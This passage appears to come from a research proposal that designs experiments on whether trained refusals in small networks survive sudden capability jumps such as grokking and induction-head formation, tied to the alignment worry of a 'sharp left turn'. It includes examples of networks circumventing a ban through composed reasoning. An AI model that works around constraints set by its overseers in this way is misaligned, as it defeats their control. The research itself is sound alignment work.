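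Because of the ban on sums, no training pair has an answer between 0 and 10, so the network never learns which output symbol stands for 7. If it stopped refusing 100 + 20, it would probably give a number other than 7. The experimenter should therefore count any number given for a banned sum as a violation, and should look for the correct sum in the hidden layer, where Nanda's group found the sines and cosines.

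### The procedure

1. **Install the constraint.** Train the network on all 3,831 pairs until it answers every one correctly, probably by about epoch 1,400.
2. **Confirm it on held-out pairs.** Under the ban on inputs, the network should refuse at least 95% of the 870 held-out banned pairs and at most 5% of the held-out allowed ones. Under the ban on sums, it can't pass this test yet and should refuse about 10% of either group.
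3. **Continue training through the jump.** Save a copy of the network, and start each version of the later training from that copy, so that the versions share everything up to that point.
4. **Measure throughout.** Test the network on all 12,769 pairs every 100 epochs.
5. **Measure again after the cleanup.** Networks can keep changing long after they generalize, so the last measurement should come at epoch 40,000.

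Li and Sreedhar fixed their thresholds and predictions before looking at the data, and labeled a run "unscoreable" if its controls failed. The same practice would help here. A network that fails the confirmation test never had the constraint, so the experimenter can't count it as having kept or lost it.

The experimenter should also check whether an addition circuit forms, for example by tracking the restricted loss, because some networks in *Is Grokking Worthwhile?* had the training curve of grokking but did not form the expected circuit.

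### What to measure

Three of the measures are simple shares of the held-out pairs:

obedience = banned pairs refused / 870
wrongful refusals = allowed pairs refused / 8,068
accuracy elsewhere = allowed pairs answered with the correct sum / 8,068

Under the ban on inputs, wrongful refusals are most likely on reversed pairs such as 60 + 5, where the small number comes second. These 1,122 pairs make up less than 10% of all allowed pairs, so a network could refuse every one and still score about 90% on allowed pairs overall. The experimenter should therefore report results on reversed pairs separately. These pairs serve the same purpose as "Tom cried because", since a network that answers 60 + 5 correctly can still add with the number 5.

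Obedience can hide a constraint that is weakening, because it records only whether "refuse" has the highest score. A fourth measure, the refusal margin, shows by how much:

margin = average over banned pairs of (score of "refuse" − highest score of any number)

If the margin falls from 10 points to 2 on every pair, obedience stays at 100% even though most of the protection is gone. Li and Sreedhar tracked a similar margin between "she" and "he". In the two runs where they could measure it reliably, it crossed zero within 100 steps of the collapse in the model's behavior.

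The experimenter should also record which number scores highest when "refuse" is left out, to check whether the network can add the banned pairs.

The last measure is the size of the constraint's circuit. The experimenter deletes each of the 512 hidden units in turn and records how far the refusal margin falls, written dⱼ for unit j and counted as zero if the margin rises. The effective number of units is then

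(Σ dⱼ)² / Σ dⱼ²

If 40 units matter equally and the rest don't matter, the result is 40. If only three units matter and deleting them causes drops of 4, 2 and 2 points, the result is 64/24, or about 2.7. A refusal that depends only on the first symbol might bypass the hidden layer, so the experimenter should also delete the four attention heads one at a time.

*Grokking Can Be Steered* (Sager, Aceituno and colleagues, 2026) used the same kind of formula to measure circuits in networks trained to add modulo 31. When the researchers changed only how training divided its corrections among the units, the effective size of the circuit, measured from the units' outgoing weights, rose from about 154 to 254 of 256 units, although the networks still added with waves. Circuit sizes are therefore comparable only between networks trained with the same optimizer and settings.

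Circuits can also shrink during the wait for reasons unrelated to the constraint. In the ordinary networks that Sager and colleagues trained, nearly all the units carried equal weight when the network first fitted its training set. By the time test accuracy reached 95%, the effective share of units had fallen to between 59% and 67%. If the refusal circuit shrinks over the same period, the experimenter should check whether the addition circuit shrinks in proportion before concluding that the constraint is fading.

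### The arms of the experiment

The experiment compares several versions of the training, called arms. In every arm, the network learns addition from the same 3,458 sums, and the arms differ in when it also sees the 373 refusals.

| Arm | Refusals in the training set | What the comparison can show |
|---|---|---|
| Kept | From start to finish | Whether the ban holds while the loss enforces it |
| Withdrawn | Until memorization | Whether the ban holds when nothing enforces it |
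| Added late | Only after the jump | How a network that can already add learns the ban |
| Never present | None | When the jump comes without a ban, and whether the network can add the banned pairs |
| Gradual learning | As in the kept and withdrawn arms | Whether the suddenness of the jump matters |

The experiment needs an arm in which the constraint is never present, because the constraint itself might change when the jump happens. Howe (2026), in *Structure-Specific Representational Priors Causally Control the Grokking Delay*, built different kinds of structure into a one-layer transformer learning modular addition and found that the grokking delay depended on the kind of structure. Refusals might also change the delay by teaching the network to treat eleven symbols alike.

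This arm also has to leave out the 373 pairs altogether. If it used them with their true sums, it would have 11% more sums to learn from than the other arms. By the power law in *Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition*, that alone would make the jump come about a fifth earlier, and the ban would appear to have slowed the other networks.

Networks trained without the banned pairs also provide a baseline for how accurately a network can add them. If these networks get only 30% of those sums right, a network that has stopped refusing the banned pairs can't be expected to do much better, and many of the numbers it gives for them will be wrong.

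Removing the refusals from the training set should not threaten the network's ability to add, because the remaining 3,458 sums are more than twice as many as in any training set that caused ungrokking in Varma and colleagues' experiments.

Weight decay is a bigger problem for the withdrawn arm. Between memorization at epoch 1,400 and a jump near epoch 10,000, a weight that training no longer maintains halves about twelve times, to below 0.02% of its original size. Any refusals stored in separate weights would be gone long before the jump, so we could learn nothing about the jump from their absence afterwards.

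It would also help to restart from a copy of the kept network saved shortly before its accuracy began to rise, and withdraw the refusals from that point. In half of the added-late networks, the experimenter can withdraw the refusals again after the cleanup and continue training for the same length of time. These networks have no jump ahead of them, so they show how fast a ban fades without one. They are an imperfect control, since Liang and Li found that image classifiers forgot chosen examples more cleanly after grokking than before.

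A further check could use the mirrored split of Tian and colleagues, which kept their networks from generalizing. If a withdrawn ban fades as fast in such a network as in one that generalizes, the jump in generalization is not needed to explain why the ban fades.

### Isolating suddenness

The kept, withdrawn, added-late and never-present networks all grok. Comparing them can show that a ban fails around the time of the jump, but the ban might have failed just as badly if the network had learned the ability slowly. Only the gradual-learning arm can test whether suddenness matters, because its networks reach the same final accuracy without the delay.

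Manning-Coe, Gliozzi and colleagues (2025), in *Grokking vs. Learning*, produced both grokking and steady learning with the same data, architecture and regularization. They trained networks with one hidden layer to add modulo 113 and multiplied all the initial weights by a chosen factor. They counted a run as grokking if test accuracy lagged behind training accuracy for longer than the network had taken to fit its training set. Networks grokked with factors above about 0.4 and learned steadily with smaller ones. Both kinds of network learned to add with waves, and their units were about equally specialized in single frequencies.

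Those networks trained on 70% of the table, so the threshold would probably be different at 30%. For the transformer in this experiment, one could instead shrink the output scale, which nearly removed the delay when Kumar's group did it. Either method changes how the network starts out as well as how suddenly it learns, so it would be best to run both. If a ban survives in the networks that learn steadily under one method but not the other, the starting weights or the output scale is a more likely cause than suddenness.

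The steady networks' final accuracy on sums should also be within about one percentage point of the grokking networks'. The steady networks have no long plateau, so the experimenter should withdraw the refusals as soon as a network passes the confirmation test. The two kinds of network should then be compared after the same number of epochs without refusals, so that weight decay has acted on both for equally long after the withdrawal. The steady networks will already be able to do some sums when the refusals are withdrawn, which is unavoidable because they learn to add while fitting their training set.

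This comparison should not include circuit size, because a smaller refusal circuit in a steady network might only reflect how the network trained. When initial weights were small, Manning-Coe and colleagues could compress some steady networks up to five times as much as the grokked ones.

### Weight decay and seeds

In the label-noise experiments, whether exceptions survived depended largely on the strength of weight decay, so a result at one strength is not enough. A reasonable sweep for this transformer would be 0, 0.1, 0.3, 1 and 3, with more epochs at the weaker settings because the delay is roughly inversely proportional to weight decay. At 0.1, the network might need 400,000 epochs instead of 40,000. The run at 0 will probably produce no jump, but it will show whether the refusals last without weight decay.

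The range of weight decay to sweep has to suit the network. In *Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition*, nearly all settings with a weight decay of 1 or more led to grokking, and fewer than 60% did at 0.1. But in *Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile* (Ootani, 2026), a transformer with only 11,856 weights that added modulo 10 grokked in 90% of runs at 0.1 and in none at 1.

Ootani's study also shows the danger of relying on single runs. Single runs had suggested that changing the number of processor threads, which affects only the order in which the computer adds up rounded numbers, cut the rate of grokking from 95% to 55%. Over 300 seeds the effect disappeared, with 74 networks grokking on one thread and 81 on four. Changing the thread count did alter the outcome for 49 seeds, some in each direction. Two other striking single-run results also failed to hold up over many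 seeds.

The experimenter should use the same seeds, data splits and hardware for every arm, and compare the arms over many seeds. If half of the networks in an arm keep the ban, the margin of error on that rate is about 26 percentage points either way with ten seeds, 17 with thirty and 10 with a hundred.

Pairing the arms by seed makes a comparison more sensitive, because only the seeds where two arms disagree count. Suppose that, out of 30 seeds, the ban fails only in the grokking network for nine seeds and only in the steady network for two. If suddenness made no difference, each of these eleven seeds would be equally likely to go either way, and a split at least this uneven would occur about 6.5% of the time, which is suggestive but not convincing. A split at least as uneven as ten to one would occur about 1.2% of the time.

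The design has six conditions, counting the kept and withdrawn versions of gradual learning separately. With two bans, five strengths of weight decay and 30 seeds, it requires 1,800 runs. Manir and Rupa trained a small network without attention for 400,000 steps in about ten minutes on a laptop graphics card. At that speed, all the runs would take about two weeks on one card, and longer with transformers. *Weight Decay Regimes in Grokking Transformers* (2026) reserves its 30-seed tests for the standard setting and those near the edge of grokking. Doing the same here would reduce the number of runs.

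### Possible outcomes

| Result | Reading | Likeliest mistaken reading |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on inputs, refusals kept: obedience stays near 100% through the jump | The ban holds across a change of mechanism while the loss enforces it | Early constraints survive a jump in ability by themselves |
| Ban on inputs, refusals withdrawn: obedience falls, and equally fast in networks with no jump ahead | Weight decay or continued training erased the ban | The jump destroyed the ban |
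| Ban on inputs, refusals withdrawn: obedience falls in grokking networks but not in steady ones | The delayed transition, or the settings that cause it, damaged the ban | The network's new ability worked against the ban |
| Ban on inputs, refusals withdrawn: obedience stays high | The ban shares weights that training maintains, or the network can't add the banned pairs and a faint trace of refusal is enough | The ban is robust |
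| Ban on sums, refusals kept: obedience rises from about 10% to near 100% at the jump | The network applies the ban to new pairs once it can work out their sums | Early training gave the network a general constraint, which then survived |
| Ban on sums, refusals kept: the network refuses its training pairs but few held-out ones | The ability generalized and the ban remained a list | The jump broke a ban that used to work |
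| Obedience is high, but wrongful refusals rise | The network learned a wider rule, such as refusing when either number is small | The constraint succeeded |
| Obedience and accuracy elsewhere fall together | Weight decay is too strong for the network to keep anything | The constraint failed while the ability survived |
| Kept networks never grok, but never-present ones do | The ban interferes with learning to add | None of these seeds counts, and the ban survives in all the rest |

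The last mistake is easy to make because researchers often exclude runs that never grok when they average the delay. Manir and Rupa also exclude them but report how many there were. This experiment would need the same count for each arm.

Obedience to the ban on sums may also lag behind the jump, as some operations lagged behind others in *The Geometry of Multi-Task Grokking*. The experimenter should therefore not judge obedience at the onset of addition.

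The earlier evidence suggests that the ban on inputs should survive if the refusals stay in the training set, and fade in both grokking and steady networks if they are removed. It also suggests that the ban on sums should generalize at or after the jump if the refusals stay, since a single rule based on the sum probably needs less weight norm than 373 separate refusals.

A clear difference between the grokking networks and the steady ones would be the most informative unexpected result. Before attributing it to suddenness, the experimenter would have to find it with both ways of producing steady learning and at more than one strength of weight decay.

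## Does answering unseen sums count as a new capability?

A network that groks modular addition gains a new ability, since it can suddenly answer thousands of sums that were missing from its training set. But Krakovna and colleagues reserve the word "generalizing" for good performance in new domains that training did not target, and the unseen sums come from the same small table as the training sums. When a network trains on 30% of the table modulo 113, each number appears in about 68 training questions, and about 30% of the unseen sums appear in the training set with the two numbers swapped. The ability also cannot extend beyond the table, because the network has symbols for only 113 numbers.

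The objection that grokking is only interpolation can mean two things. In the strict sense, a network interpolates if it predicts the answer to a new question from its similarity to training examples. The addition circuit that Nanda's group reverse-engineered calculates the answer instead. In a looser sense, a network interpolates if the test questions lie among the training questions. They do in this case, so the tests cannot show whether the network's ability extends to anything unlike its training data. The sharp left turn requires abilities that extend this way, and researchers have looked for them in several experiments on networks that grok.

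### New sums and new tasks

Nanda and Lieberum trained a network on 700 five-digit sums, such a tiny share of the possible sums that practically every test question was new. They chose 700 by searching for the point just above the amount of data at which the network only memorized. The test questions were new combinations of familiar parts, so the task is closer to the addition table than it seems. The network reads and writes numbers digit by digit, and a five-digit sum consists of five single-digit sums with carries. There are only 100 possible pairs of digits, so each pair appears about seven times in each column of the training examples.

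*Learning to grok* (He, Doshi and colleagues, 2024) tested networks on whole tasks missing from training. Each task was a formula z = ax + by modulo 29, which gives 29 × 29 = 841 possible tasks. A prompt contained up to 32 examples from one task but not the values of a and b, so the network had to use the earlier examples to answer the later ones.

With few training tasks, six-layer networks learned to recognize which of their stored tasks a prompt came from. They could then answer new questions about that task but not about an unfamiliar one. With 256 or more training tasks, they could also solve tasks they had never trained on. He and colleagues identified two methods that the networks use for this:

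- **Ratio matching:** the network looks for an earlier example that is a multiple of the question. If (1, 4) gives 14, then (2, 8) gives 28.
- **Modular regression:** the network combines several examples. If (1, 4) gives 14 and (3, 5) gives 21, then (4, 9) gives 35, which is 6 modulo 29.

Two-layer networks relied on ratio matching, which needs just multiplication and can answer only about 29% of questions when the prompt contains ten random examples. As the number of examples grew, four-layer networks switched to modular regression, which needs both multiplication and addition, and solved new tasks almost perfectly. They combined simpler skills to do something training had not covered, which researchers call skill composition.

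Solving unseen tasks is a real extension of ability, although all the tasks belong to one family and use the same 29 symbols. It resembles grokking less closely, because the change depended mainly on the number of training tasks and not on long training. The ability was also temporary in one case, where six-layer networks with 256 training tasks got better at unseen tasks and then worse as training continued.

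The networks also became less accurate on their training tasks as they improved on new ones. He et al. take this as a sign that the networks had stopped looking tasks up in a stored list and started working them out from the examples. If an experimenter had taught such a network to refuse one particular task, the refusal might be attached to an entry in that list and disappear with it.

### Composition and comparison

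Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024) found in *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners* that grokking can produce an ability that extends to new material in one task but not in another. In their composition task, a transformer had to chain two facts. Given that Barack's wife is Michelle and that Michelle was born in 1964, for example, it should be able to work out when Barack's wife was born. The researchers invented 2,000 entities and 40,000 facts about them. The network learned 5% of these facts only individually, never as part of a two-step training question.

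The network answered over 99% of its training questions correctly after about 14,000 steps, but its accuracy on new two-step questions about the ordinary facts was at most 9.2% by then. That accuracy became almost perfect after about 50 times as many steps, which is a clear case of grokking. On two-step questions about the facts that had been set aside, the network showed no sign of success even after 2 million steps.

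In the comparison task, the network learned attributes of 1,000 entities, such as their ages, and had to compare two entities, for example by saying which was younger. The researchers set aside 10% of the facts in the same way. This network also grokked, but afterwards it could compare entities using the set-aside facts as well.

Wang and colleagues explain the difference by where the networks store their facts. To answer a composition question, the network looks up the first fact in its lower layers and the second in its upper layers, so it needs two copies of any fact that can come second. No training question used the set-aside facts as a second step, so training never put a copy of them in the upper layers. In the comparison task, the network looks up both facts in parallel in the same layers, so one copy is enough. A design in which layers share their weights did better on the set-aside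 facts, which is consistent with this explanation.

The networks grokked both tasks, so the two would have looked alike to someone who tested only ordinary new questions. Only tests on the set-aside facts showed how far each ability generalized.

The researchers also conclude from these experiments that the mix of training data matters more than the amount. If there are N single facts and φN two-step training questions, a memorizing network must store (1 + φ)N answers, while the generalizing circuit stores at most two copies of each fact, or 2N. At φ = 7.2, memorizing takes about four times as much storage. At φ = 18, the network was 96.7% accurate on new questions before it had finished fitting its training set. When the researchers added entities but kept φ the same, the delay relative to training did not change. This fits the circuit-efficiency theory of Varma's group, since adding data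 favors the generalizing circuit only if it makes memorizing less efficient by comparison.

*Is Grokking Worthwhile?* tested whether a network that had grokked composition could use facts it learned later. Its transformers shared weights between layers and learned 2,000 new facts in further training. They could immediately use a new fact as the first step of a two-step question. When the new fact came second, they identified the right intermediate entity but failed to give the answer. Networks trained on a fuller set of two-step questions learned without grokking's long delay and transferred what they had learned equally well, so in this setting grokking gave no more transfer than better data did.

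### Rules with a missing entry

*Transformers Can Learn Rules They've Never Seen* (Gray, 2026) describes a test in which relying on similarity to the training examples leads to the wrong answer. The network predicts how a row of cells, each 0 or 1, changes over time. A cell's next value is 1 if an odd number of cells among itself and its two neighbors are 1. Gray removed all direct feedback on one of the eight possible three-cell patterns.

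Suppose the missing pattern is 110, which has two 1s and so gives 0. The three patterns that differ from it in one cell are 010, 100 and 111, and all give 1. Gray proves that several standard methods based on similarity, including nearest-neighbor prediction, always get the missing entry wrong.

The network can still learn the entry from its consequences. It predicts four time steps, using its own predictions as the input for the next step. A wrong value for 110 at the first step causes errors in neighboring cells at the second step, where the network does receive feedback. After 50 epochs of training, a two-layer transformer recovered the missing entry in only 8 of 80 runs. Gray then trained networks for 220 epochs on patterns that had failed at first, and 47 of 60 runs succeeded. For two of the eight patterns, some runs settled on a different rule that also fit the training data.

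Accuracy on the missing entry stayed near zero until the network got about 85% of the visible cells right, and then rose sharply. Below that level, other mistakes probably mask the errors that the missing entry causes. The network needed feedback from later steps to succeed. In a version with 32 patterns, eight of them hidden, all ten runs succeeded when the network predicted four steps, and none did when it predicted one.

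A second test used chains of two operations on whole numbers, such as an "exclusive or" followed by an "or". The network trained on 48 of the 49 possible pairs of operations. Gray closely studied four choices of the missing pair, and the network's average accuracy on them ranged from 28% to 73%, compared with 0% for nearest-neighbor prediction. The network had seen each operation in other pairs, so this is another case of skill composition.

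Gray shows that a transformer can work out part of a rule that nobody demonstrated to it. This is closer to the sharp left turn than filling in a table, but only slightly, because the visible cells contain enough information to determine the missing entry, which a separate program could deduce from just two time steps. The result also matters for tests of constraints, because leaving the answers to forbidden questions out of the training data does not guarantee that a network will be unable to work them out.

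### Delays in language models

Large language models are much broader than any of these networks, but grokking is harder to define in them. They usually train on each piece of text about once, so there is no small training set to memorize over thousands of repetitions. Their training text also has no matching set of test questions.

Li, Fan and Zhou (2025), in *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?*, studied ten saved versions of OLMoE, a language model with 7 billion parameters. They counted a piece of training text as memorized once the model's loss on it became low and stayed low, and compared memorization with the model's scores on tests of mathematics, coding, common sense and specialist knowledge. The scores usually began to improve steadily only after the model had memorized a good deal of related text, and the model had to memorize more for mathematics and coding than for the other two subjects.

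A study of the language model OLMoE reports "local" grokking, in which the model generalizes on different groups of data after different delays, and the delays tend to be longer for groups it memorizes later. The study found no point at which the model generalized on all the data at once, as a network does in modular addition. OLMoE sends each input through a selection of specialized subnetworks, and the routes for different inputs became more alike after the loss had leveled off. This resembles the hidden changes that occur before small networks suddenly generalize.

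The evidence for the delays themselves is weaker than it looks. Li and colleagues grouped the test questions by when the model began to answer them consistently, so each group's accuracy had to rise at about that point. They also gave each version of the model some extra instruction-following training before testing it.

Muckatira, Shivagunde and colleagues (2026), in *A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models*, object to that extra training and to the lack of a held-out set. They trained their own models, with 35 to 130 million parameters, on about 200 million tokens of web text. They then tested whether the models gave a higher probability to the grammatical sentence in a pair, where guessing would be right half the time. For each pair, they found the shortest phrase that contained the grammatical difference and the context needed to judge it. Pairs whose phrase appeared word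 for word in the training text stood in for a training set, and the others for a test set.

In all five kinds of grammar in Muckatira and colleagues' main analysis, the models reached 80% accuracy first on phrases they had seen and later on those they had not. In at least two of three training runs, this lag was larger than in nearly all random divisions of the same pairs. But the researchers had excluded kinds of grammar that the models learned very early or never learned well, and a sixth kind that met their criteria showed no lag. The results show that such delays occur, but not how common they are.

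The delays also look quite different from those in modular addition. They fit within the first 2,000 training steps, and the models did not first reach perfect scores on one set while scoring at chance on the other. The delays might also arise because phrases found word for word on the web contain more common words, which a model early in training may handle better anyway, and the random divisions do not rule this out.

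The closest match to a jump in capability comes from reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful answers. *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) used it on families of problems that a language model had failed in every attempt. Rewarding partial success at first, and later only complete success, produced a sudden change from failure to mastery. The model could then apply what it had learned to further problems of the same kind and to new combinations of skills, but it still failed on problems that needed a fundamentally different approach. The paper calls this change grokking, although the model failed at the task before the jump and did not start by memorizing the answers.

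### Checking a constraint on a second operation

One could test extension in the basic experiment by training a ban on one operation and checking it on another that the network learns to generalize later. Suppose a network learns to multiply and add modulo 97, but must refuse any multiplication whose first number is below 10. The experimenter leaves all 970 additions that start with such a number out of the training set, because including their true sums would teach the network that the ban applies only to multiplication. Once the network has grokked both operations, the experimenter asks it for 5 + 60. The ban has extended to addition if the network refuses, but not if it answers 65.

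Both rules fit the training data, so the result would show how the network extends a ban beyond that data. Networks trained without any ban would again be the baseline for whether a network can answer 5 + 60 at all.

The experiment needs the two operations to generalize at clearly different times. In *The Geometry of Multi-Task Grokking*, networks trained only on multiplication and addition generalized on both within about 200 steps of each other on average at weight decays of 0.2 and above, too close for this experiment. Adding a third operation, x² + y², separated the two times in some runs. The table shows when test accuracy reached 90%.

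| Weight decay | Run | Multiplication | x² + y² | Addition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 17,900 | 24,800 | 30,500 |
| 1 | 2 | 15,700 | 17,500 | 19,000 |
| 1 | 3 | 12,300 | 13,000 | 13,900 |
| 0.3 | 1 | 62,100 | 62,400 | 62,300 |
| 0.3 | 2 | 51,900 | 53,600 | 53,300 |
| 0.3 | 3 | 47,800 | 47,800 | 47,800 |

(*Spectral Edge Dynamics Reveal Functional Modes of Learning* gives the same three numbers as the first row but assigns the earliest to addition. The table is more likely to be right, because multiplication came first in all three runs at that weight decay.) At a weight decay of 1, the gap between multiplication and addition ranged from 1,600 to 12,600 steps. An experimenter could therefore use this setup but would have to measure the gap in each run.

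These networks have a separate output layer for each operation, which would invalidate the test, because a network that learned to choose "refuse" in the multiplication layer would have learned nothing about that symbol in the addition layer. *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers* used a more suitable format, in which a symbol between the two numbers names the operation and all operations share one output layer. However, a mixture of addition, subtraction and multiplication did not grok on 30% of the table, although each operation did so alone. The experimenter would therefore need a larger data fraction, which would probably shorten the delay before grokking and leave less time to install the ban.

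The same paper gives some idea of which bans might carry over. In its experiments, parts of a network that had grokked one operation were frozen while the rest was trained on another. The embedding from addition sped up subtraction but hindered multiplication. The layers after the embedding transferred well between addition and multiplication, while those from subtraction did not help even with subtraction itself. For most higher-degree formulas, reusing parts gave no benefit or prevented grokking.

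A ban that depends on how the network represents numbers might therefore extend from addition to subtraction but not to multiplication. Testing several pairs of operations would show whether a ban is less likely to extend between operations that are less alike.

A version using the facts about entities would be closer to the alignment worry. The experimenter would teach the network to refuse direct questions about Michelle, then ask when Barack's wife was born, which doesn't mention Michelle by name. Before grokking, the network probably couldn't answer unless it had memorized that exact question. Afterwards it might be able to, and so get around the ban. Wang and colleagues' findings suggest that the ban would fail, because training on direct questions might store the refusal only in the layers that handle the first step.

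This test is harder to set up. The network would have to learn the facts about Michelle before it learned the refusals, because a network that had seen only refusals would have no facts to reveal. The experimenter would also have to check that weight decay had not erased the facts in the meantime. In the original composition task, grokking took roughly 700,000 steps in an eight-layer network, so running many seeds would take far more compute than it does for modular addition.

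Both experiments are feasible with existing methods, and the arithmetic one needs only modest changes to networks that researchers have already trained. They test a much smaller jump in capability than the sharp left turn would involve. Multiplication and addition use the same numbers and the same kind of answer, whereas Soares's forecast concerns whole sciences. If a ban failed to carry over from multiplication to addition, that would still be informative because the gap is so much smaller, but success would be only weak evidence about larger gaps.

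## Would other sudden transitions in training make better tests?

Modular addition has drawbacks as a test of constraints because the new ability is narrow and the weight decay that usually produces it also weakens the constraint. Language models go through a transition early in training that reduces both problems. During this transition they gain much of their capacity for in-context learning, which means using information in the prompt to do a task without any change to the weights.

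### How an induction head works

The component behind this transition is the induction head, whose formation Howe forecast in small language models. It needs two attention heads in different layers. Take the text "Mrs Dale met Mr Finch and Mrs", and suppose that each word is one token, the unit in which a language model reads text. The model predicts the next word in two steps:

1. A head in an earlier layer copies information about each token to the position after it. The position of "Dale" now holds a record that "Mrs" came just before.
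2. At the final "Mrs", a head in a later layer searches for a position with a record of "Mrs". It finds "Dale" and raises that word's score.

The second head is the induction head. The procedure works for any two tokens, even a pair that never appeared together in training, because it depends only on their order in the prompt.

Neither head can do this alone. The second head needs the first head's record linking "Dale" to "Mrs", and that record doesn't affect the prediction without the second head. If a and b are the strengths of the two heads, the benefit is roughly proportional to a × b. When both are 0.01, raising a by 0.01 adds 0.0001 to the product. When both are 0.5, the same change adds 0.005, or 50 times as much. Training therefore improves the pair very slowly at first and then quickly.

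Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, analyzed 34 transformers during training. They measured in-context learning by how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th. In models with more than one layer, the difference in loss was below 0.15 until about 2.5 billion tokens of training, rose to roughly 0.4 by about 5 billion, and stayed there. The model's probability for the correct 500th token thus rose from about 1.2 to about 1.5 times its probability for the correct 50th token. Induction heads formed in the same window, which covers perhaps 1 to 2% of a large model's training. One-layer models developed neither the heads nor much in-context learning.

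To test whether the heads caused the improvement, Olsson and colleagues let each attention head blend information from a token with information from the one before it. This does the first head's job within a single layer. One-layer models then learned in context, and deeper models did so earlier in training. In small models made only of attention layers, removing the induction heads eliminated almost all in-context learning. The evidence for large models is mainly correlational, and another mechanism that formed during the same period could account for part of the improvement.

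The new heads also made some predictions worse. In the opening paragraph of *Harry Potter*, the models got better at completing "Dursley" when the name recurred, but worse at predicting "Potter" after "Mrs", because "Dursley" had already followed "Mrs" twice. A new circuit can therefore override something a model learned earlier, even if weight decay has not affected it, and the same could happen to a constraint.

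### An ability that fades

In-context learning does not always last. Singh, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, trained 12-layer transformers to label images of handwritten characters. Each prompt contained eight labeled images followed by one to label. Some of the eight showed the same character as the last image, so the network could copy their label. Every character also kept the same label throughout training, so the network could instead store the labels in its weights.

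To see which method the network used, the researchers replaced the labels in test prompts with 0 and 1, assigned at random. Only a network that read the labels from the prompt could then do better than chance. This ability appeared, peaked and then disappeared, while the training loss kept falling and the network slowly came to rely on stored labels. Earlier work missed the decline because it stopped after 500,000 steps, before the peak.

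Singh, Chan and colleagues describe this decline as the opposite of grokking, since the network moves from a more general method, copying from the prompt, to a less general one, storing thousands of labels. A penalty on the size of the weights, similar to weight decay, seemed to prevent the decline for as long as they trained, though too strong a penalty brought it back. The penalty's preventive effect is consistent with the theory of Varma's group if copying takes smaller weights than storing the labels. Tianyu He and colleagues saw a similar decline in modular arithmetic.

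Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025) later found that the two methods share parts. In *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, they used a two-layer transformer and shorter prompts, each with two labeled images and one to label. Their network ended up using a hybrid method instead of relying on its weights alone. It remembered which label belonged to a character but still needed that label to appear somewhere in the prompt, though the label could be beside the wrong image.

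The researchers could separate the methods by swapping the two labels in the prompt, because a network that follows the prompt gives the swapped label and one that relies on its memory gives the original. The answers shifted gradually from the swapped label to the original. To find where the change occurred, they combined layers saved at different points in training. Replacing the second layer with its final version barely changed the network's behavior at any point after the heads formed. The second layer copied labels under both methods. The change was in the first layer, whose heads switched from attending to the previous token to attending to their own position.

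The shared layer also helps to explain why in-context learning appears even though it does not last. When the researchers trained a network on prompts that only in-context learning could solve, it learned very slowly. It learned quickly when they gave it a second layer from a network that had finished training on the original task and switched to the hybrid method. They call this mixture of help and competition "strategy coopetition". In-context learning appears first because it is useful and lies close to the path towards the hybrid method, and because the hybrid method develops slowly. Once a network had fully learned the hybrid method, in-context learning did not emerge even on data that normally produces it.

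They used this explanation to make in-context learning last. In the original data, the labeled image of a character and the image to be labeled were usually different drawings, which makes matching them harder. When the two images were identical, in-context learning persisted.

Turnbull and Simon (2026) argue in *You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning* that an ability can fade without any competition between circuits. In their task, each prompt contains L input-output examples that follow a hidden rule, a list of d numbers β. The training prompts use only a limited pool of rules, so the best method for them is to work out which of those rules is in use. An unseen rule has to be estimated from the examples.

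They studied kernel machines, which cannot learn new features, and found that these learn the method for training prompts in stages. First they learn the average rule in the pool, μ. Then their estimate is approximately

estimated rule ≈ μ + L / (L + d + 1) × (β − μ)

With 16 examples and a rule of eight numbers, the estimate moves 64% of the way from the average to the true rule, whether or not that rule is in the pool. With more training, further terms move the estimate towards the nearest rule in the pool, and performance on unseen rules gets worse. On this account, the general method is an early stage of memorizing the pool.

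The theory also made a successful prediction about transformers. Its later terms depend on how the pool departs from a bell-shaped distribution. Turnbull and Simon trained 12-layer transformers on 256 rules and changed the pool to remove one of these departures, without reducing the number of rules. The networks kept the general method throughout training. The task is a form of linear regression, so the result does not contradict the change that Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues traced to the first layer of their network. But the result makes linear regression a poor setting for testing constraints, because there may be no change of mechanism to test them against.

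### A constraint tested on tasks in the prompt

The parallel experiment would teach a network a constraint before its induction heads form, then test it on tasks that appear only in the prompt. *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks* (2026) describes a suitable network with two layers and one attention head per layer. Each prompt contains four pairs of symbols and then a query, and the network must give the query's partner. Of the 80 symbols, 16 are common, which allows the network to store their pairings in its weights, and 64 are rare, which requires it to use the prompt.

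Suppose that the common symbol B normally goes with Q, and that the experimenter wants the network never to output Q. Early training replaces the answer Q with "refuse". Once induction heads form, the prompt can give any symbol a new partner:

| Prompt | If the network learned "never output Q" | If it learned "refuse after B" |
|---|---|---|
| B has no partner in the prompt; the query is B | refuse | refuse |
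| The prompt pairs B with M; the query is B | M | refuse |
| The prompt pairs K with Q; the query is K | Q is forbidden, so refuse | Q |

Before the heads form, only the first kind of prompt is a fair test, and a network with either rule would pass it. The third tests whether the constraint extends to the new ability. The experiment would run as follows:

1. **Install the constraint.** Train the network on prompts that don't contain the query's partner, so that copying is useless and the network has to store the pairings and the refusals. Stop as soon as it refuses reliably, since a network that has learned too much from stored answers might never form induction heads.
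2. **Let the heads form.** Switch to prompts with random pairings. In one version, Q still occurs as the right answer, with the label "refuse". In the other, Q never occurs as the answer.
3. **Test throughout.** Every ten steps, give the network all three kinds of prompt, as well as ordinary new pairings. To confirm that the heads have formed, measure how much more the second head attends to the right answer than to the wrong ones. *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024) used a similar measure, which rose as the loss fell suddenly.

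As in the grokking experiment, the baseline is a network that never had the constraint. Its training should also exclude Q as an answer, because a network that has never had to output Q might be unable to copy it.

One-layer networks could serve as a further control, because they can form the equivalent of induction heads only with the change that Olsson and colleagues made. Networks with and without the change would learn the same refusals and then train on the same new prompts. If the refusals after B faded in both, continued training would be the likely cause. If they faded only in the network that formed the new circuit, the circuit would be the more likely cause.

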